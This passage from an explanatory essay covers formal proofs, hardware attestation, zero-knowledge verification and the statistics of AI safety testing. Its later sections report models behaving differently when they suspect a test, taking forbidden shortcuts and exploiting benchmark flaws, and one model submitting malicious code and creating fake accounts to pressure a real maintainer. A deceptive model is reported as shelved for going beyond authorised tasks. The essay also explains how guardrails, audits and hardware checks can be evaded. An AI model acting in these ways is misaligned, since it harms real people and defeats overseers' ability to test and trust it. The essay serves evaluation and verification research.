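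AI has made some very large proofs much easier to produce. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had published the proof in September. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by its staff produced this version in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

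In both cases, mathematicians had settled what to prove long before the agents started. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A person can check that the computer proved this statement without reading the rest of the proof. We have no comparable one-line statement of what it means for a car to drive safely, or for a model to delete nothing the user would miss.

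Easily produced proofs could still help people find mistakes in specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two candidates differ. For the braking car, an agent could prove that the specification allows the controller to release the brakes in front of a parked lorry, and show the case to an engineer. If each answer took little effort, engineers could ask hundreds of questions about what a specification allows, but they would still have to judge which answers matter.

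If AI agents write both the specifications and the proofs, and developers reward them for finishing, training may favour weak specifications because they are easier to prove. Engineers would then have to use some of the time they save on proofs to read the specifications closely.

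## What can signed evidence from hardware show about an AI system?

A good specification and a correct proof protect people only if the car runs the network that engineers checked. A mechanic might have installed an old weights file, or a supplier might have swapped in a cheaper model. When a language model runs on a remote server, the customer can't inspect the machine. Attestation addresses this last step, from an implementation to a running device, by having a chip sign a statement about what it has loaded.

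### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The details differ between manufacturers, but the process that Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues certificates that link the chip's signing keys to the manufacturer.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software (the firmware, then the operating system, then the application) goes through a hash function before it runs. A hash is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file, and with a good formula, nobody knows how to find two files that share one.
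3. The chip folds each hash into a register. The new value is the hash of the old value combined with the hash of the next layer.
4. A verifier, the party that checks the machine, sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the register's value and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, uses the random number to rule out an old report, and compares the register with the value that the approved software would produce.

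Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so with an altered operating system the final value won't match the expected one, even if every later layer is genuine.

Attestation is most useful together with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and encrypts its memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), which run most large models, now have a form of TEE. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a verifier can confirm that a particular Hopper GPU came from NVIDIA and is running in its protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs, whereas some older reports say the protection doesn't extend to several GPUs working together.

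Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the checking steps on an emulated security chip. The chip's report included the hash of a record of an AI agent's action. The verifier program accepted a correct report, flagged one in which Sokolov had changed the entry representing the model, and identified an old report as out of date. It also rejected a false record attached to a genuine report. The test shows that the protocol can work, but it used no real hardware, and the model's entry was a placeholder rather than a hash of actual weights.

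Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using protected GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run private AI services that use TEEs, according to Gloria Z. But customers who use the leading models through ordinary APIs mostly can't get signed evidence from the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's API for its Gemini models didn't offer attested computation and that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document any.

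### What a hash of the weights identifies

If the report includes a hash of the weights, a verifier can confirm that the device loaded the same file that someone tested or proved something about. A regulator could use this to check a claim like Waymo's that every affected car had received the school-bus fix, though the violations continued after the fix.

The hash of the weights doesn't show how the network behaves, so a network that fails to respond to cyclists can still have a valid hash. Flipping one bit of a weight may barely change the network or may ruin it, depending on the bit. Either way, the hash changes completely, and the new hash doesn't show whether the change was harmless.

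A hash identifies only what engineers put into it. Gloria Z warns that with a bad scheme, two different models can share a hash even if the hash function is sound. Suppose the scheme covers the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not their arrangement. A layer that fills a two-by-two table with them row by row turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3), while one that fills it column by column gives (1, 2). A language model's answers also depend on hidden instructions and software settings, so the signed report has to cover those too. The security company Trail of Bits emphasised omissions of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

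The register normally records what the machine loaded at launch. If radiation flips a bit in memory an hour later, the register doesn't change. Attestation also doesn't reveal mistakes in the approved software. If engineers approved a version that scales the radar distances wrongly, the hashes still match.

### What developers and governments could build on it

Researchers have proposed several ways to use signed reports as evidence about a test, a safeguard or a whole data centre. Traffic recording and zero-knowledge proofs support similar claims without relying on a chip that both sides trust.

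| Proposal | Claim it could support | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit | This model obtained this score on this test | Prototype with a small model |
| Guardrail proof | This guardrail program ran before this reply | Prototype with public code |
| Workload certificate | This chip ran this program with this model and data | Protected chips are on sale, but use in treaties needs research |
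| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | These chips followed this rule, such as a limit on training | Design that may need years of development |
| Traffic recording | The operator's account of a job matches what its servers sent and received | Draft design, partly from existing components |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This output came from the model that the developer committed to | Working research software, but slow |

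### Attestable Audits

A company may refuse to give an auditor its model's weights, which are valuable. The auditor may refuse to give the company the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by having both parties load their secrets into a TEE:

1. If the model is too large, the company can have a TEE produce a compressed version that stores each weight with fewer bits. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
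2. A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it. The company and the auditor check the report, then use the key to send the model, the test program and the test data.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases only the overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.
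4. When the company later offers the model to users, another TEE checks the model's hash against the log and shuts down if it doesn't match. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The team tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They compared the prototype with the same compressed model outside a TEE and with an uncompressed one on a GPU.

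| | TEE, four processor cores | No TEE, four processor cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, so the run cost 2.2 times as much as one without a TEE and about 48 times as much as one on the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 for the GPU comparison, which matches the cost of the run without a TEE. Nearly all of the slowdown came from running on CPUs, because Nitro Enclaves couldn't use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and newer measurements suggest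 it could be much lower.

A third party can use the log to check that a model with a given hash got a given score on a test with a given hash. If the questions are secret, the third party can't check whether they were any good, and a test with a single trivial question would produce an equally valid signed statement. People then have to trust the auditor, or the regulator who approved the test. The third party also can't tell from the log whether a good score predicts how the model behaves in use.

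Similarly, the signed link between the full model and the compressed one shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In the table, the compressed model scored about seven percentage points lower on MMLU, although the GPU run also allowed longer texts. An audit of the compressed model is therefore only indirect evidence about the full one.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the system in court after an accident to prove that the car's driving model had been through the audit. This could settle which software was running, but not whether the audit had covered the situation in which the car crashed.

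### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many developers of online AI agents promise that a guardrail, a program that checks messages or actions for safety, stands between the agent and the user, but the user normally can't confirm this. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail in a TEE, inside a wrapper program that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The TEE measures the wrapper and guardrail, and the developer then loads the agent, which stays private. For each reply, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply.

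The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails, one for unsafe content and one for factual errors. The check detected every change they made, whether to a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed report or the reply itself. The system made replies about 34% slower on average. Its server cost 19 cents per hour, 18.5 times as much as a minimal unprotected one.

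The content guardrail caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the team's test set, so a valid proof can easily accompany an unsafe reply. A dishonest developer can also practise getting around the guardrail, because its code is public. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as a proof of safety.

The measured program also has to be sound, because an agent that can run commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the guardrail. In the prototype, the content guardrail was a language model on an outside company's server. The report could show that the wrapper called the server, but the user still had to trust the company to run the right model. The guardrail also missed 46% of unsafe examples, which seems harder to fix than either of these gaps.

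### Keeping track of a data centre

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development would need evidence about thousands of chips over months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking the uses that a company or state declares and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

Workload certificates would help an inspector check whether a job was what its operator had declared. The chip would sign a record of the job, with hashes of the program, the model and the data. The inspector could then ask to examine some of the hidden material inside a protected environment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attestation for this purpose still needs research. One of its reasons, the lack of support for several GPUs, looks out of date, but protecting a few linked GPUs is still far from accounting for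 a training run on thousands. Baker and colleagues also list the unsolved software problem of reliably identifying the code, model and data when the operator tries to disguise them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. It would see everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and both would sit in a sealed enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The guarantee processors could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a training run had used fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

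The chips could also enforce rules. A chip might halt a large training run that has no licence, or stop working if its owner skipped a firmware update. This makes the proposal more powerful than attestation alone, but also easier to abuse. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any change to the rules. The original idea came from Dalrymple, who also led the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. The two proposals have a similar weakness, because someone has to state the rule precisely enough for a machine to check it.

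Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, avoids trusting the AI chips by recording their network traffic:

1. A splitter copies the light in the optical fibres that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A simple device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
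3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre.
4. Separate computers, at least one of them trusted by each side, repeat the work that the operator claims to have done and check it against the rules. Only a result on which they agree leaves the room.

The repetition has to produce exactly the same output, so the operator must also record details such as the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the servers processed together. Changing the batch size alone changed the labels in the network that Szász and colleagues built.

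Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, then n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre has processed a million jobs or a billion. But if only one job in a million breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a large secret training run than at detecting a single request for help with a weapon.

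Cankaya calls the design a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Network monitoring equipment is already common, but some components don't exist in the required form, and nobody has tested the complete system.

### Proofs that don't need a trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on mathematics instead of a signature from hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each output, the developer then proves that the committed weights produce it from the given input. Faking such a proof is practically impossible, and the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

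These proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter proof would take 13 to 20 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret.

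Another problem with most such systems, which Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, is that they prove the result of a whole-number version of the model, while customers use a floating-point version that can give different answers. Song's system instead checks a random sample of the floating-point calculation and allows for rounding errors.

By default, this system accepts a response even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Song argues that it still catches the most likely ways to save money, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% multiplies the work needed for a proof by about 6.6. Even in a less demanding mode, the system needed 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

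Zero-knowledge proofs can support the same claim as an attestable audit. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 131 seconds, counting only the operations that the team measured. At that speed, 500 such texts would take about 18 hours, which might be acceptable for an audit before release but not for every reply to a customer.

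### Whom one has to trust

A signed report is only as reliable as the keys behind it. According to Gloria Z, anyone who can obtain a chip's key or certify a new one could in principle sign a report about software that never ran. The verifier therefore has to trust the chip maker to design the chip correctly, protect the keys and refuse requests for false certificates, even from its own government. Sokolov likewise says that attestation changes where trust is needed but doesn't remove the need for it.

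Running the same audit on TEEs from different makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, would make a false result harder to produce, because it would have to get past all of them. But each TEE would hold a copy of the model and the test, so a fault in any one could leak both.

The reliability of signed evidence also depends on who has custody of the machines, because researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on trusted execution environments. In a commercial data centre, guards and locked cages make such attacks less likely. Under a treaty, these protections may not help, because the party with the strongest reason to cheat may own the building and employ the guards.

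The verifier also needs a complete inventory of the chips, because a report covers only the machine that produced it. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If its operator secretly uses 1% of this capacity, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations per second and reaches 10^24 operations, a limit from one draft treaty, in about 116 days. The hidden work might run on unlisted chips, or on listed ones alongside approved jobs, and every report from the approved jobs would still be correct.

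Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but verifiers still need an inventory because they can't demand proofs for jobs they don't know about.

### Could rivals base an agreement on this?

Supporters of these methods note that a state may be willing to limit its AI development only if its rivals do the same, but none of them wants inspectors to see its models. Petrie and colleagues hope that a device with an open design could do the job of a trusted inspector without revealing secrets. Baker and colleagues would add other kinds of evidence, such as power measurements, whistleblowers and intelligence work, so that an agreement wouldn't depend on the chips alone. Gloria Z expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of the technology.

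Petrie and colleagues estimate when cheating would not be worthwhile. In their model, an agreement is stable if quick detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, the parties see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and they consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Cheating is then worth almost the same as keeping the agreement, so a government that sees a smaller risk of catastrophe or a larger prize would have a reason to cheat.

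Cankaya also wants verifiable agreements, but thinks researchers should give much lower priority to chips that two rival states can both trust. New hardware takes years to develop, and nobody has a good way to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden flaw. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Petrie and colleagues concede that their proposal could take several years, and see this as a reason to start early. Cankaya's argument seems stronger for an agreement that has to work soon, although Cankaya's design needs physical inspections and guards that rivals may find hard to accept.

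Signed evidence from hardware is weaker evidence of safety than of compliance. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't be used to distinguish a search for software vulnerabilities to repair from a search for ones to exploit, because the computation is the same. Baker and colleagues say that even if a state can prove it kept a model below a certain amount of training or a certain test score, a separate analysis is needed to show whether that rule reduces the risk. For instance, a limit on training operations would be among the easier rules to verify, but it wouldn't restrict what anyone does with models that stay below it.

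## What can behavioural tests show, and what does looking inside the model add?

An attested test result can show which model got which score, but not how the model will behave once people use it. Engineers need statistics and several assumptions to predict that behaviour from the score, and the statistics alone limit what they can claim.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials don't influence one another. The chance that n trials in a row go well is

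(1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a long clean run would be a strange coincidence. Statisticians therefore ask how large p could be before the chance of such a run drops to 5%, and they call the answer an upper limit with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

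If testers drive the braking car at 500 obstacles and it never hits one, they can conclude that it hits fewer than 0.6% of such obstacles. For a driver who needs the system ten times a year, that still allows a collision about every 17 years.

US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show that a self-driving car does better, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it needs about 474 million miles, and if two occur, it needs about 630 million. A car that is safer than the average driver may well fail the test of 300 million miles without a death. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

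A target of one failure in a billion hours is far harder to demonstrate, because it takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but this still required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of them fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli found that no feasible experiment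 could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another s clean hours at

t / (t + s).

After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is one half, and the chance of ten more is about 9%. These figures assume no prior opinion about the system's reliability, but engineers know how similar systems have performed and how carefully they built this one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with testing justifies stronger claims, though not strong enough for the most demanding targets. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence would have to come from the prior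 opinion, which would then need its own justification.

### What 271 million miles show

Cars are an easier case than airliners because human drivers set a lower standard and a fleet drives many miles. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
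| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo makes the comparison as follows:

1. It counts the crashes that it has to report to the US regulator, whoever was at fault. For serious injuries, it also requests the police reports.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and miles driven in the areas it serves, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
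3. It adjusts that rate for where its cars drive within each city, because some streets are more dangerous than others.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

Without the last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Human drivers probably leave some airbag crashes unreported too, so not correcting for those may make Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

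The 95% figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small can easily be due to chance, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is still likely to be between 85% and 99%. That is strong evidence that Waymo has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have on the same roads and in the same conditions.

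The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in the 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show that Waymo's death rate is below a human rate of one. A company that prevents serious injuries probably prevents deaths too, but this assumes that the two fall together.

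The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This may be because a car can more easily avoid turning into someone's path than being hit from behind.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). This reduction is smaller than the one in Waymo's own figures, but the two are hard to compare because the analyses may not count the same kinds of crash.

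The school-bus problem would not have shown up in any of these crash rates, because a hazard affects them only after it causes crashes, and Waymo knew of no collisions from this one.

### A new city, a new release

The 3/n limit assumes that the test conditions resemble those of use. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta because Waymo had none in its 8.6 million miles there. That mileage puts the upper limit at 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta miles alone are therefore too few to show that Waymo causes fewer serious crashes there than human drivers do. In Austin, 21.1 million miles without a serious crash give a limit of 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

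Waymo could use its record in Phoenix and San Francisco to support a stronger claim about Atlanta, but it would have to assume that whatever makes the cars safe in those cities also works in Atlanta, despite different weather, road layouts and driving habits. So far this seems roughly true, since Waymo's rate of injury crashes in Atlanta is 87% below the human rate. But nobody could have known that beforehand from the Phoenix data, and the assumption would be harder to justify for a city with snow.

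The limit also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace 300 million miles takes almost three years. Waymo replaces its software much more often. If each release counted as a new system, none would be in use long enough to demonstrate a low death rate. Counting old miles in full would hide the effect of a faulty release, such as the August 2025 one that changed how the cars behaved around school buses.

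It may be better to treat each release as a trial. If a company has issued 50 comparable releases and none made the cars noticeably more dangerous, fewer than 6% of its releases are likely to do so. This is evidence about how well the company develops and checks its software, but weaker evidence that the release on the road today is safe. The calculation only works if the company would have noticed a release that made the cars more dangerous.

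### Conditions that tests leave out

An overall failure rate is an average over conditions:

p = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + …,

where each w is the share of use that takes place in one condition and each p is the failure rate in that condition. If 1% of driving is in fog and all the tests are in clear weather, the tests provide no limit for fog, however many there are. Testers can do better by adding 300 clean runs in fog. That limits the failure rate in fog to 1%, and the contribution of fog to the total to one in 10,000. This method works well for conditions that somebody has thought of, which is the same restriction that applies to a list of requirements.

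The length of a test also limits what it can show. Before Anthropic used its language model Claude Mythos Preview more widely within the company, it carried out a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Running 1,250 copies at once would give a company 30,000 hours of behaviour in a day, but no copy would have worked on anything for longer than 24 hours, so the test would miss a model that goes wrong only in the second week of a task.

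The institute concludes that pre-deployment tests are necessary, but that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This fits the statistics, because ordinary use produces far more trials than testers can, and does so under the conditions the system must actually handle, but users also suffer the consequences when it fails.

### When the system can tell that it is in a test

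The remaining assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Engineers could usually, but not always, take this for granted. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during it. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this deliberately. A language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about AI tests and it can detect when a situation looks artificial. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

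It is now very common for a model to consider that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The 96% figure shows how little the tests could establish by themselves, although it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. A model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and may act the same way whether or not it suspects one. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without a failure and suspects a test in 960 of them. Normally the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.3%. If suspicion might have prevented every failure, only the other 40 tests are evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't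 suspect a test, and the limit rises to 7.5%. Those 40 may also be unusual cases.

How much this matters for safety in use depends on how often the model also classifies real tasks as possible tests. If it did so for nearly all of them, testing and use would be alike in this respect, and the ordinary limit would again be about right. If it did so for few of them, the tests would mostly show how the model behaves on tasks it classifies that way.

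Experimenters can test whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports doing this with a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

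Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment, but other results in the post support the same conclusion. In most of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated, but it did exploit flaws in a programming benchmark that nobody had built as a trap. Someone who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the model much more honest than it was.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both, an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

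Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Stating only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect. Naming the test's true objective changed the success rate substantially, and naming a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. This may explain why peralice got such a large effect from one sentence, since "measures agent behaviour" is a strong hint about the objective. The two experiments also used different companies' models, which may instead explain the difference.

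A test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is in use. OpenAI has begun to track this gap directly, which seems the right response for common mistakes. The gap is harder to track for rare and serious mistakes, because researchers need enough failures in real use to estimate how often they happen, and testing is largely meant to prevent those failures.

### What a model says about an act, and what it does

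In July 2026, AISI gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, a standard cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

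AISI then rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It often attacked in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

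AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, since it could state it when asked, but that knowledge didn't reliably affect its actions during a task. Asking a model whether an act is harmful therefore provides little evidence about whether it will commit the act.

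Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's attack on people as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. They reject the argument that attacking people the model takes to be simulated isn't a real failure of alignment, just as shooting someone in a video game doesn't make a person violent. They seem to be right, at least in this case. The people in the original incident were real, the model had bad reasons for thinking they weren't, and it could reason the same way in ordinary use. It had also attacked in cases where it could say that real people would suffer.

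Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This range applies only to a model with its safeguards off and an open internet connection, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for the released product. But a single run in which the model goes outside its task is enough to refute the claim that it never does. Tests are much better at refuting a claim like that than at establishing it.

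Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, and they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rates alone don't show whether the improvement is genuine or the newer models are better at recognising the scenario as a test.

### Tests that stopped a release

Tests can change what companies do even when their results are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

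Given what Hsu and Arnesen found, the model might have behaved better in real use than in the tests. Holding it back was still reasonable, because a needless delay does much less harm than releasing a deceptive model to the public. The argument for approving a model after a clean test is weaker, because it relies on all the assumptions above, most heavily when a failure would be severe.

A pass also means less if a company retrains and retests until it gets one. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 14 independent attempts with equally inadequate models, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%. Training on the test, or on something very like it, is worse, because the model can learn to pass without improving elsewhere. Fresh tests that the developers haven't seen would avoid both problems, but good ones take time to write.

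Companies also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders have started to examine whether the tests are valid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, announced in November 2026, in which staff from the research organisation work at OpenAI's offices and review how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

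### Who decides whether a robot succeeded?

The 3/n limit also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A crash is usually obvious, but it can be hard to tell whether a robot has put a glass down safely. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring the behaviour of learned robot controllers, which roboticists call policies. It calls all the methods verifiers, although most of them prove nothing.

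| Who or what judges | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Watches two recordings and picks the better one | Expensive, and people may disagree |
| A written rule | Checks that the gripper closed within 25 cm of the table | The rule or the measurements may not fit the task |
| A trained network | Watches a video and estimates whether the task succeeded | May misjudge behaviour unlike its training data |
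| The policy itself | Reports how uncertain it was about its actions | Describes the policy, and the outcome only indirectly |

A written rule can return a margin as well as a yes or no. If the rule requires the gripper to close within 25 cm of the table, closing at 10 cm meets it with 15 cm to spare, and closing at 30 cm misses by 5 cm. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they can only be as good as the rule.

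Wan and colleagues find that high scores generally reveal the least about the task when they come from the methods people can use most cheaply, early and often. Human judgments are the closest to what people want, so researchers use them to train cheaper judges, which can score many more runs than a person could watch. Each substitution adds a possible source of error.

A judge that misses failures weakens the limit in a simple way. If it detects a fraction c of them, n runs without a reported failure show only that the failure rate is below about

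3 / (c·n).

With 1,000 clean runs and a judge that detects 60% of failures, the limit is 0.5% instead of 0.3%. Somebody has to measure c, usually by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a fixed set of recordings. If engineers then train the policy to please that judge, the policy may learn to make mistakes the judge overlooks, and the c measured before training would no longer apply.

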